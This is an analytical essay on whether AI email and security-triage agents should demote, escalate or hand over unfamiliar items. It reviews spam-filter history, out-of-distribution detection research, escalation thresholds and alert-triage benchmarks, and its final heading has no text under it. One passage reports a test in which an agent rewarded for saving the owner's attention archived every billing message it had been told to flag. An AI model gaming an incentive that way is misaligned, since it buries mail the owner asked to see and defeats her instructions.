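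Another problem with using this record to defend demotion is that spam filters learn what junk looks like and block messages that resemble it, whereas our agent would demote messages that resemble nothing it has seen. One method in the same tests compared each message with a large group of earlier ones. At λ = 999, which penalizes mistakes very heavily, it blocked a message only if the earlier ones closest to it were all spam, so it let through whatever it could not clearly identify as junk. At its best setting, it caught just 16% of the spam but wrongly blocked nothing, and it was slightly better than no filter at nearly every setting.

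### Blue Mountain's greeting cards

Microsoft's first attempt to ship a learned spam filter shows how a whole class of wanted messages can look like junk. Heckerman (2023) says in his research memoir, *Heckerthoughts*, that he proposed the filter in January 1997 after he received three pieces of junk mail within about a day. By late 1998 it was in a test version of Outlook Express, Microsoft's free email program.

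Blue Mountain Arts let people send free electronic greeting cards from its website. The recipient got an email from the company's server with a link to the card. A filter could easily mistake this email for advertising, although a friend or relative had sent the card. The Irish Times' *Hard feelings over greeting cards* reports that 9.1 million people visited the site in November 1998. That month Microsoft launched a competing card service, and Blue Mountain's users began to complain that their cards were landing in the junk folder.

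Accounts of what happened next differ. Heckerman writes that his team met Blue Mountain at once and promised a fix by the end of the week, but Blue Mountain sued first. He calls the press coverage that followed "fake news". Microsoft (1998) said that the filter was off by default, that the cards went to a folder anyone could open, and that an independent laboratory had seen the filter treat Microsoft's own cards the same way. The Irish Times reported that the laboratory ran its tests after Blue Mountain sued, and that Blue Mountain said it had evidence that Microsoft's cards had got through before then. Heckerman himself mentions one Microsoft card that passed at a setting that blocked Blue Mountain's.

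The court sided with Blue Mountain at each early stage. The first order, from December 1998, required Microsoft to tell Blue Mountain how to get its cards past the filter and to warn users that the filter might catch legitimate mail, according to Samson's summary in *Hartford House, Ltd. v. Microsoft Corporation, et al*. In January the judge found that Microsoft had not posted the warning as ordered, according to Computerworld's *Judge: MS must warn users about e-mail filter*. He then issued a preliminary injunction that gave Microsoft 30 days to keep the cards out of the separate folder, as InternetNews' *Blue Mountain Wins Round Against Microsoft* reports. The San Jose Mercury, which Webster (1999) quoted on Linux Today, wrote that the judge believed Microsoft had intended to undermine a competitor. He held that view before a full trial, so it doesn't settle Microsoft's intent.

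Both accounts weigh against demotion by default. If Heckerman is right, a careful team unintentionally buried personal mail from one of the busiest sites on the web. If the judge was right, the company that ran the filter used it against a rival. That second possibility also deserves some attention because today's inbox agents come from companies that also sell advertising, shopping or other services.

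Blue Mountain could fight back because it had millions of users to complain and a well-known antitrust lawyer, but the man writing about the uncle's house would never find out that anything had gone wrong.

Microsoft removed the filter and did not ship one until 2002, when a programmer slipped it into MSN 8, the company's internet software, shortly before release. Heckerman also regrets that the released filter was no longer personal. The early versions learned from each user's junk folder and typically made one false alarm for hundreds of correct decisions. He now spends at least an hour a month searching his junk mail for messages he wants.

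### What Priority Inbox did with strangers

Google's Priority Inbox kept the personal element. Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (2010), explain that it predicted whether a user would act on a message, for example by opening or replying to it, within a set period. It added two scores. A global model, trained on everyone's mail, gave a score g, and a personal model gave a correction u for how this user differed from the average. The probability of action was

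p = 1 / (1 + e^−(g + u)).

Suppose the global score for a message is −2, which alone gives a probability of 12%. If the owner always answers this sender, her personal model might add 1.5 and raise it to 38%. A stranger's message gets no such boost, so its score mostly reflects what an average Gmail user would do with a similar message.

The system was probably weakest when a sender had no history. On 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, the global model alone was wrong 45% of the time. Adding personal models cut this to 38%, and adding personal thresholds cut it to 31%. These error rates are far higher than in ordinary use, where accuracy was about 80%, because users mostly mark messages when the system has made a mistake. But the improvement from personal data suggests how much is missing when the sender is new.

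The system also erred towards demotion, marking important mail as unimportant three to four times as often as the reverse. Aberdeen and colleagues argue that many of these were not real mistakes, since people open plenty of mail they admit is unimportant. They also note that the system learned only from messages the user had an opportunity to see. This restriction matters more once an agent hides messages.

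Google found that about 2,000 of its employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues with similar mail volumes, and 13% less time reading unimportant mail. Employees may have chosen whether to use it, so some of the difference could come from the kind of people who did.

For our business owner, 6% of half an hour is just under two minutes a day. Losing 100 minutes to one extra missed message every eight weeks would cancel that gain. Some mistakes were acceptable in Priority Inbox because it left the less important mail further down the same page. An agent that hides unfamiliar messages would save her more time, but she would lose that protection.

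### Recent tests of inbox agents

Lucca's experiment is the closest recent test of whether an agent wrongly ignores mail. He compared a simple classifier trained on his own labels with several AI models that had no training on his mail. The classifier recognised noise most accurately (90%), but it ignored 12 of the 68 emails that needed a reply or a task (18%). Google's Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small model, was 81% accurate on noise and ignored three of the 68 (4%).

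Gemma missed fewer needed emails because it demoted fewer emails overall. It left 40 noise emails in the inbox and created 19 useless tasks, while the classifier left four and created two. When Lucca gave the classifier a stricter threshold, assuming that a missed email was ten times as bad as a useless task, it ignored seven needed emails and left 33 noise emails in the inbox. He found no significant difference in total cost among the leading systems, so a user could reasonably prefer either kind. Larger models than the ones he tested may do better.

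These miss rates combine new and known senders, but Lucca shows why new senders are hard. When he had already labelled another email from the same address, copying the sender's relationship to him (client, supplier, family and so on) was right 98.6% of the time. He could do this for 63% of the emails. When he asked models to infer the relationship from the text of a message, the best model was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common relationship. He concludes that an agent should ask about a new sender instead of guessing.

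People find this hard as well. Two other readers relabelled 60 of the emails without seeing Lucca's labels. They agreed closely with him on the type of each message, but their agreement with him on whether it needed a reply was only 0.15 and 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance. Reading the text better would still not show which emails he needed to answer.

Other benchmarks mostly don't test how agents treat unfamiliar items. One triage task in *EmailBench* (2026) tells the agent to move mail from three automated senders to one folder, then mail marked high-importance to another, and all remaining unread mail to "FYI Only". The benchmark would score an agent as correct for putting a stranger's unmarked email in "FYI Only".

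Rewarding an agent for saving attention can make it demote even items it was told to raise. In a test from *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), a fictional product manager wanted customers' messages forwarded and anything financially significant flagged. The instructions also scored the agent on how much of the manager's attention went to core work, and messages about billing complaints lowered that score. The agent archived all four billing messages it should have raised. Those messages were familiar, so an agent with this incentive would have even less reason to hesitate before demoting an unfamiliar item.

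### Senders whom demotion fails

Demotion works best for senders who have an ongoing relationship with the owner, because they will notice her silence and know how else to reach her. Unfamiliar messages come mostly from people who have no such relationship, and some of them will write only once.

Other senders can't retry. The alert about the owner's website comes from a program that sends each warning once. A traveller who has found her lost passport may be writing from a hotel computer an hour before a flight. A message that passes through several agents could also be demoted by any of them. If each of three agents demotes one in five messages from strangers, only about half (51%) get through. In a simulation on a real email network, Sreedhar and colleagues found that when only half the agents used the better inbox, searches that relied on forwarding recovered 5% of what they found when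 all agents used it, while searches that went only one step recovered 42%.

The errors also affect some groups more than others. In 2002, spammers took over many badly protected mail servers in Asia, mainly in Korea and China. Fawcett reports that some internet providers responded by briefly blocking all email from certain Asian countries. Most of the blocked email may well have been spam, but an honest sender in Seoul could do nothing to look less suspicious.

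Language models can also react to a name or the script it is written in. In *MortarBench* (2026), researchers added deposits to bank statements and asked models which ones could be of foreign origin. The models picked out 74% of the deposits with non-English names, and 92.4% when the name was in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. When the same names were written in Latin letters, the figure fell to 52.9%. The script alone can therefore make an item look much more unusual to a model. However, the question invited the models to use names as evidence, so the result does not show that they would rank such a sender's email lower.

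*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tested models both by telling them that a person writes in dialect and by showing them a passage in dialect. Earlier research had found that models show less bias when a prompt names a group than when the writing only implies it, which is almost always the situation an inbox agent faces.

An average miss rate can hide this. Suppose one in ten of the owner's important messages comes from someone who writes in another script, and the agent misses 22% of those and 2% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is 4%, as good as Gemma's in Lucca's test. If the owner has just started selling abroad, the messages the agent misses most often are from the customers she is trying to win.

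Testing messages one at a time may not reveal such a bias either. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five language models play a professor who receives emailed requests for papers, data or a CV. In a pilot, every model approved every request, whatever country it came from. When the models could grant only one of two requests, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from poorer countries, while two small models favoured people from the Global North. A triage agent with room for only twenty messages a day also has to choose some messages over others.

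## Whether an agent can recognise an item it does not understand

Escalation, quarantine and demotion by default can be applied only to items the agent recognises as unfamiliar. If it mistakes the court letter for a receipt, it will file the letter with the receipts whichever policy it follows.

### Low confidence and distance from known examples

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it comes from a different source or class than the training data. Software usually flags such inputs when the model's confidence is low or when the input is far from known examples.

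A classifier gives each category c a probability p(c | x) for the item x. Its confidence is the largest of these:

s(x) = max over c of p(c | x).

The score s(x) is the maximum softmax probability, named after the function that turns a classifier's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one. The program flags the item if s(x) is below a threshold. Wiggins's sorter uses this score to skip messages below 0.5.

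To measure distance, the program represents each item as a list of numbers, e(x), and compares it with the average μ_c of each known category. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, here in its squared form:

d²(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ.

The matrix Σ describes how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Suppose an agent uses only a message's length and its number of links, and longer newsletters usually have more links (a correlation of 0.9). A newsletter that is one standard deviation above average on both has a squared distance of about 1. One that is one standard deviation above average in length but one below in links has a squared distance of 20, because that combination is rare even though neither number is unusual by itself.

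### Why both signals can miss something new

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither score measures whether an item is new. Low confidence means the classifier cannot choose between the labels it has. A large distance means the item has unusual values for the features the classifier learned, but the classifier learned only features that help separate the known categories.

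In their simplest experiment, they trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, because nothing in the training had required it to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen new item is scored as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

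An inbox sorter could fail in the same way. If it has learned to separate newsletters, receipts and invitations, it may rely on unsubscribe links, sums of money and dates. A court letter with a case number and a fee would then look much like a receipt.

Confidence is also an unreliable sign of whether an item is unfamiliar. Many ordinary photographs show several objects, so a classifier has low confidence in any one label even though it was trained on thousands of similar photographs. Confidence-based scores separated these photographs from new images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Many new images, meanwhile, get confident labels. Across 14 image models, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of new ones on average.

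The results for text were worse. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96.3% accurate on its own dataset, but at the same kind of threshold it accepted more than 95% of the sentences from a second dataset and more than 92% from a third, which is about what chance would produce. Accepting sentences from one of these two datasets may do little harm, because it poses the same task with similar sentences. The other differs more, because it turns questions and answers into sentence pairs.

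The usual repairs helped less than one might hope:

- **Adding an "anything else" category.** Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to porcupines.
- **Training the model to be unsure about outliers.** This improved detection on most of the image sets, but it cut accuracy by more than ten percentage points on blurred or otherwise altered versions of familiar images.
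- **Measuring disagreement among plausible models.** The disagreement shrinks as the training data grow, even though new kinds of item still exist.

Detection is still possible, and Li and colleagues accept that existing methods do reasonably well on some benchmarks. But a designer cannot assume that a method that catches one kind of unfamiliar mail will also catch a court letter.

### Rejecting hard and foreign items at separate costs

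An agent has reason to hand over both the photography survey, which it finds hard, and the court letter, which is foreign to it. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for doing both. It sets a cost c_in for handing over a familiar item and a cost c_out for deciding a foreign one, and the remaining weight, 1 − c_in − c_out, falls on mistakes with familiar items. The agent should hand over item x when

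(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − max p(c | x)) + c_out × P_out(x)/P_in(x) > c_in.

The ratio P_out(x)/P_in(x) compares how common such an item is among foreign items with how common it is among familiar ones. If c_out is zero, the rule reduces to Chow's.

Suppose c_in is 0.1 and c_out is 0.3, which leaves 0.6. The survey's highest probability was 0.45, so its score is at least 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33, and the agent hands it over. The court letter that scored 0.9 for "ignore" gets only 0.06 from the first term, and under Chow's rule the agent would file it. But if the ratio is 0.2, the second term adds 0.06, and the total of 0.12 is just enough for the agent to hand the letter over.

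Narasimhan and colleagues also prove that a threshold on confidence alone can give arbitrarily bad decisions when some items belong to none of the known categories. For example, if a message fits "newsletter", "receipt" and "invitation" equally well, a classifier with only those three categories gives each a probability of one third, whether the chance that the message is none of them is 1% or 99%.

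Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) reach a rule of the same form in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*. Their rule multiplies the ratio by π/(1 − π), where π is the share of incoming items that are foreign, so the best decision also depends on that share. When ten of the owner's 200 messages are foreign, this factor is about 0.05. When she starts selling abroad and the number rises to a hundred, the factor becomes 1, so the same evidence that a message is foreign should count 19 times as much.

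P_out is unknown, so the learned version of Narasimhan and colleagues' rule needs two samples to estimate the ratio, one that mixes familiar and foreign incoming items and one that contains no foreign items. An email agent could use last month's inbox for the first and a few hundred messages the owner has confirmed as ordinary for the second. The method would then learn what past foreign items looked like.

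Narasimhan and colleagues tested how much this matters. When the foreign images in training came from the same source as the test images, the learned version did best on five of seven image sets. When the sources differed, versions trained only on familiar images often did better. On photographs of house numbers, for example, the learned version had an error score of 0.289, compared with 0.204 and 0.223 for the two versions trained without foreign images. The rule can therefore learn to catch foreign marketing after seeing earlier examples, but this gives little assurance that it will catch the first letter from a court.

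The rule is still useful because the owner can give more weight to catching foreign items than hard ones. Franc and colleagues also found that combining a score for likely mistakes with one for novelty consistently beat the leading methods that use a single score.

### How language models decide when to escalate

Instead of estimating a ratio, a designer can ask a language model whether to act or hand the item over. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, whose formula gave the escalation threshold, tested how eight models make this choice. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of four families.

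The questions came from recorded human decisions, so each had a known answer. The models predicted whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would judge a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each model made a prediction, then saw that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human.

In the main test, the prompt also stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was for that type of case, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied this figure to find the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold. The last column below uses their formula to show how much worse a mistake would have to be than an escalation for that threshold to be right.

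| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 to 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 to 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 to 1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 to 1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 to 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 to 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. Model size did not predict caution. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model was much less cautious than the smaller one.

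None of the eight models suits an owner for whom a miss is 100 times as bad as an interruption. She needs a threshold of 99%, so six of the models would act alone too readily, and the other two would bring her most of the items they handled.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

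An agent's estimate of its own performance can be accurate on average but far off on particular kinds of items. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it underestimated itself by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan decisions and overestimated itself by as much as 27 on some Wikipedia comments. An owner who checked only her agent's overall calibration would miss these errors, and the agent could easily be overconfident about her unfamiliar mail.

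Telling a model how much worse an error is than an escalation helped more when the model also reasoned at length. If an error is four times as bad, the right policy is to escalate whenever the stated accuracy is below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0% of the time by default, 63.9% when the prompt gave the ratio, 61.9% with lengthy reasoning alone, and 78.8% with both. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 75.8% with the ratio, 73.2% with more reasoning, and 87.1% with both.

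### What fine-tuning could not supply

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples, worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used worked answers to train Qwen3.5-9B to take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice essentially 100% of the time at six cost ratios from 2 to 1 to 50 to 1, including on the film task, which the training had left out.

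Without the accuracy figure, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an invented accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%.

Even 84% overstates the model's ability, because at some ratios any figure it might invent leads to the same choice. At 50 to 1, an agent should escalate unless it is at least 98% sure, so any invented figure in that range leads it to escalate. At 2 to 1, any figure in the range leads it to act. The invented figure matters only at ratios in between, and at 4 to 1 the model was right only 48–68% of the time. At the owner's ratio of 100 to 1, the model would escalate every message for which it had to invent an accuracy figure.

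An agent doesn't have this figure for an unfamiliar item. If it has sorted 300 receipts and the owner has corrected three, it can estimate its accuracy on receipts at about 99%. For its first court letter, it has no such record. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to use a known accuracy, but not that it can recognise when its accuracy is unknown.

Ordinary software could help recognise unfamiliar items by counting past items of the same kind whose outcome the owner confirmed, and flagging the new item if the count is near zero. This would stop the model from making up a number, but someone still has to define "the same kind". If the software groups messages by whether they mention a fee and a reference number, it would count past receipts as the same kind as the court letter and fail to flag the letter.

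In an additional test, however, six of the models readily escalated questions about what people would choose in moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. They did so between 68% and 100% of the time, whether or not the prompt stated an accuracy. A model may therefore react to an item's subject when it has no figures to use. An agent could similarly learn to hand over anything from a court, if someone thought of courts in advance.

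### Whether doubt leads models to ask for help

Newer experiments do find a link between doubt and asking for help, but the penalty for asking has surprisingly little effect on whether models ask. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A correct answer earned one point, and a model could give up points to use an expert's answer instead of its own.

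All seven models asked the expert more often when they were less confident. When waiting for the expert carried no penalty, they asked on 38–98% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0–52% in their most confident tenth. But they still asked 20.8–94.1% of the time at the highest penalty, where asking made no sense because even a correct expert answer left a model worse off than a wrong answer of its own.

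The models also barely responded to the quality of the help. When asking carried no penalty, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 percentage points to a rise of 5.6. In a wider comparison of 46 models, 16 clearly asked more than half the time when the penalty was so high that asking always lowered their score.

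Two further results suggest doing the calculation outside the model. When given accuracies and costs as plain numbers, the seven models chose the better action only 58.5–69.0% of the time. They did much better when the prompt stated the expected score of each action, but in a related test with three of the models, adding a table of expected scores made their own answers less accurate. You et al. then let a simple external rule choose between a model's answer and an expert model's answer to each trivia question. The rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices.

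The external rule did just as well when You et al. replaced the model's confidence on each question with its average accuracy across all questions. So the gain came from weighing the consequences correctly, and the model's doubt about a particular question added nothing measurable. That is a poor sign for triage, because an average is the same for every item and cannot identify an unfamiliar one.

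Confidence was somewhat more useful in a text simulation of household tasks. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) passed individual steps from a smaller model to a larger one when the smaller model's uncertainty about its next action was high. They calculated uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced. The best of these measures gave a bad step a higher uncertainty score than a good one about 71% of the time. Uncertainty measured over the model's written reasoning was less reliable.

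One small model completed 68% of tasks alone and 81% when it handed about 15% of steps to a larger model, which completed 78% by itself. Handing over steps at random raised the small model's figure to 77%, so most of the improvement came from getting help at all, and a smaller part from getting it at the right moments. Random handovers would help much less with the owner's inbox, where there may be one important letter among 200 messages.

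The small model also tended to become unsure late in a task, after it had already gone wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a warning should be judged partly by whether it comes while recovery is still possible. A triage agent often files a message in a single step, so it has no later steps in which doubt could build up.

Piatrashyn and colleagues set their threshold to allow about five handovers per task, much as an owner might set an attention budget. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) calls this choice heuristic and notes that reliable guarantees require explicit calibration. But calibration needs past cases with known outcomes, and these records are again lacking for new kinds of item.

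Confident errors also make an agent ask for help less often. In a simulation, Shaikh took the cases an agent would get wrong and gave a growing share of them the same signals as the cases it would get right. When that share reached 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help in 37% of cases, down from 47%. An owner who tracked only escalations would think the agent was handling its cases better.

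### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests whether models decline factual questions they cannot answer, and deducts points for wrong guesses. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model guessed on, among those it did not answer correctly. The three lowest rates on the leaderboard were 1% for MiniCPM5-1B (a very small model), 12% for G9v3-3B and 13% for G9v3-39A5B.

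Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, but neither was among the three models with the lowest guessing rates, so both guessed on at least 13% of the questions they did not answer correctly. A model can also get a low guessing rate by declining almost every question, which would make it useless for triaging an inbox.

A model could have learned the answers to these questions, but an agent could not work out from general knowledge whether the stranger's note about the uncle's house concerns an inheritance. A good result on the test is therefore encouraging but does not establish how the agent would treat the note.

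### New does not mean important

An agent that could detect novelty perfectly would still have to decide which new items matter, and many important items would not be new.

| | Important | Unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | The receipt for a passport renewal, which the owner must print | A weekly newsletter |
| **Unfamiliar** | A genuine summons from a court | A furniture dealer's first letter about the uncle's house |

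Suppose 5% of the owner's ten unfamiliar messages a day are important, and 2% of her 190 familiar ones are. On average, she then receives 0.5 important unfamiliar messages a day and 3.8 important familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector would flag only about 12% of her important mail, and 95% of the messages it flagged would be unimportant.

Security software can flag harmless programs as dangerous because they are unfamiliar. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a malware scorer on the raw bytes of Windows programs. It separated malware from harmless software almost perfectly as long as the harmless programs were built with toolchains (the sets of tools developers use to build software) represented in its training data. Canale then left one toolchain out of training and tested the scorer on harmless programs built with it.

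The scorer rated 18% of these harmless files above 0.999, where 1 means certainly malicious. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it would have sent 29.9% of them for closer inspection, compared with 0.09% of harmless files from known toolchains. It had learned to recognise the toolchains instead of the malware. Any threshold high enough to keep false alarms at 1% or less would have caught no malware.

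A rule that escalates low-confidence items would have missed the problem, because the scorer's confidence was extremely high. Here, harmless new files looked dangerous, which is the opposite of the error with the court letter, which was important but looked like junk. An unfamiliar item can be scored too high or too low, depending on which familiar items it resembles.

Novelty works as a warning sign only while new things are rare. In Canale's simulated company network, the detection system treated a program's first appearance as suspicious, but gave this signal less weight the more often it occurred. When staff began to install 300 new harmless programs a day, the system went from catching 70% of attacks by new malicious programs to catching 5%. A score based on the programs' contents restored detection. The owner's agent would face the same problem once she starts selling abroad and half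 her mail is unfamiliar.

### Whether broad pretraining solves the problem

Most of these failures come from classifiers with narrow training. A large language model's training data includes court letters, probate notices and server alerts from many companies, so it should encounter far fewer unfamiliar messages. If so, recognising unfamiliar items might matter less each year.

There is good evidence that an agent's ability to recognise unfamiliar items depends partly on the features it uses. Li and colleagues found that larger models with broader training detect new images better because they learn more features that could distinguish them. In Canale's test, a second scorer that used each file's structural features instead of its raw bytes still caught 99.2% of malware from the unseen toolchain. A file that looks strange from its raw bytes can therefore look ordinary from its structure.

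New items are also not always hard to judge. Canale trained another malware classifier on three months of data and tested it on the next eleven. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total. The classifier still caught 70–96% of this malware, compared with 97–99% of malware from known families.

But performance improved slowly with scale in the hardest comparisons. Li and colleagues trained a detector on labelled examples of new images and similar familiar ones, to estimate the best anyone could do at separating the two using a model's features. Even with the largest model, trained on images from across the internet, the detector's error was above 5%. Existing detection methods, which do not get labelled examples of the new images, did worse.

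Inbox agents face a greater difficulty because an item's importance depends on the owner's life, and pretraining covers only kinds of document. In Lucca's test, models that could read his emails well were still poor at inferring his relationships with the senders.

Broad pretraining may even make the flag less reliable. A small classifier might at least register the court letter as unusual. For a large model, the letter is an ordinary example of a common document, so a test for strange text will not flag it, even though the agent is no better able to rank it. An agent should therefore also check the owner's records to see whether she has dealt with the sender or the matter before. The court and the furniture dealer would both fail that check, so the agent would still need a policy for them.

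## How well AI agents decide which security alerts to dismiss

Even if an agent notices that it has never handled anything like the court letter, it still has to interpret what it finds when it investigates. Security alerts provide the most direct tests of this because researchers can replay recorded attacks, so they know which alerts an agent should not have closed.

### An agent that has to find its own evidence

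In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a test called ALERT-BENCH. They replayed four days of records from a test network through ordinary monitoring software, which raised alerts about both an attack and routine activity. Their sample has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. The attacker mostly searched a web server for hidden directories and scanned its WordPress site for weaknesses.

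The agent starts with one alert and can search the surrounding records by computer, user, address or time. It then dismisses or escalates the alert. Tsegai and colleagues tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with five common ways of organising its reasoning. The counts below are calculated from the rates and totals they report.

| Method | What the agent does | Attack alerts missed, out of 225 |
|---|---|---|
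| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and answers | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each in light of the last | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its decision | 115 (51.1%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its decision | 158 (70.2%) |

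The simplest method missed the fewest attacks. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed the most.

### When a search finds nothing

Many of the misses began with a search that returned no records. Suppose an alert reports an odd request to a web server, and the agent searches for other activity from the same address. It finds none, perhaps because it searched the wrong hour or because the attacker sent only one request from that address. The agent concludes that nothing else happened and dismisses the alert.

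ReAct dismissed 69 of the 70 attack alerts for which it found no records (98.6%), and 47 of the 155 for which at least one search returned something (30.3%). The corresponding rates for Direct-Prompt were 80.0% and 27.6%. The two methods therefore judged attacks about equally well once they had records, but ReAct more often found none. Its later searches could also make its decisions worse. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search returned something, but only 11.9% after two had returned nothing.

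An empty search is evidence that an alert is harmless only if an attack would probably have left records where the agent looked. In this test, empty searches provided almost no such evidence. Across the five methods, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those (18.4%) came from the attack. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so the agents would have done about as well by dismissing the same number of alerts at random.

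The habit can still look sensible to someone who checks only how often dismissals are correct. Of these dismissals, 82% were correct because most alerts were harmless. If only one alert in a hundred came from an attack, the same habit would be correct about 99% of the time.

(These results are correlations, and attacks that leave few records may be harder to recognise in any case. But finding no records barely changed how often the agents dismissed harmless alerts.)

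Agents are especially likely to make this error with unfamiliar items, because searching for their history usually finds nothing. If the owner's agent searches her mail for the court's name and finds nothing, it has only confirmed that the letter is unfamiliar. An agent that reasoned like ReAct would treat the empty result as a reason to file the letter away.

### Why a second look made things worse

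Asking an agent to check its own work, a common remedy for careless answers, did more harm than good in ALERT-BENCH. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, fixing 16 mistakes and turning 79 correct decisions into wrong ones. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, fixing 25 mistakes and introducing 132.

Self-Refine mostly changed dismissals to escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. In 74 of its 95 reversals, it found no new records and only reinterpreted the evidence it already had. Chain-of-Verification mostly changed escalations to dismissals, so the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

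Comparing separate investigations would have helped more. All five methods missed the same 26 attack alerts, but at least one escalated each of the other 199. A rule that escalated an alert whenever any method did would have caught 88.4% of the attack alerts. It would also have sent analysts 143 harmless alerts, and in total they would have had to examine about 27% of the sample.

*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a rule of this kind. The system sends each alert to one or more specialised agents, such as those for unusual logins or newly created accounts, and escalates the alert if any of them does. On records of real investigations, its false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools.

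But the system labels an alert "undetermined" when the evidence is insufficient, and it treats "undetermined" as a category that needs no action. By default, it therefore demotes the alerts that none of the agents could judge.

### A stricter standard of proof for dismissal

The five methods made roughly as many searches before dismissing an alert as before escalating one, and four of them had found less when they dismissed. A wrong dismissal is harder to correct than a wrong escalation, so it would be reasonable to investigate more before dismissing.

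Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA that requires more evidence for dismissal. It divides the work between three roles played by the model and one played by ordinary software:

1. The Strategist decides what to search for. The software runs up to five searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed.
2. The Strategist proposes a decision and cites the records that support it.
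3. The Adversary sees the proposal and the records, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for records that contradict the proposal and for gaps that could change it.
4. The Judge decides, or names the missing evidence and orders another round. There can be at most three rounds.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. It can dismiss one only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the investigation was complete enough to justify closing the alert. Its instructions also state that "absence of corroborating threat events in tool searches is not by itself sufficient".

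On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven attack alerts (3.1%). It sent 230 alerts (18.4%) to analysts, which is close to the minimum needed to catch every attack alert, since 18.0% of the alerts came from the attack. Only 12 of the 230 were harmless. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one.

The separate Judge contributed less to this than one might expect. In the main test, it correctly overturned 31 of the Strategist's proposals, but all 31 were to escalate harmless alerts. It never caught an attack that the Strategist had proposed to dismiss.

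In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist alone and the full system each caught 50. The full system raised one false alarm instead of five, but processed more than five times as much text. Most of the fall in misses therefore probably came from the Strategist's instructions and the record of its searches. The instructions call dismissal the higher-stakes decision and tell the Strategist to try other searches when one finds nothing.

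An inbox agent could adopt the stricter standard without the other roles. Under that standard, it could file the furniture dealer's letter after finding that he runs a shop and sends the same letter to many households, but not just because the owner's mail never mentions him. Demoting items by default fails this standard because the agent files them when it has no evidence either way.

### How far the result carries

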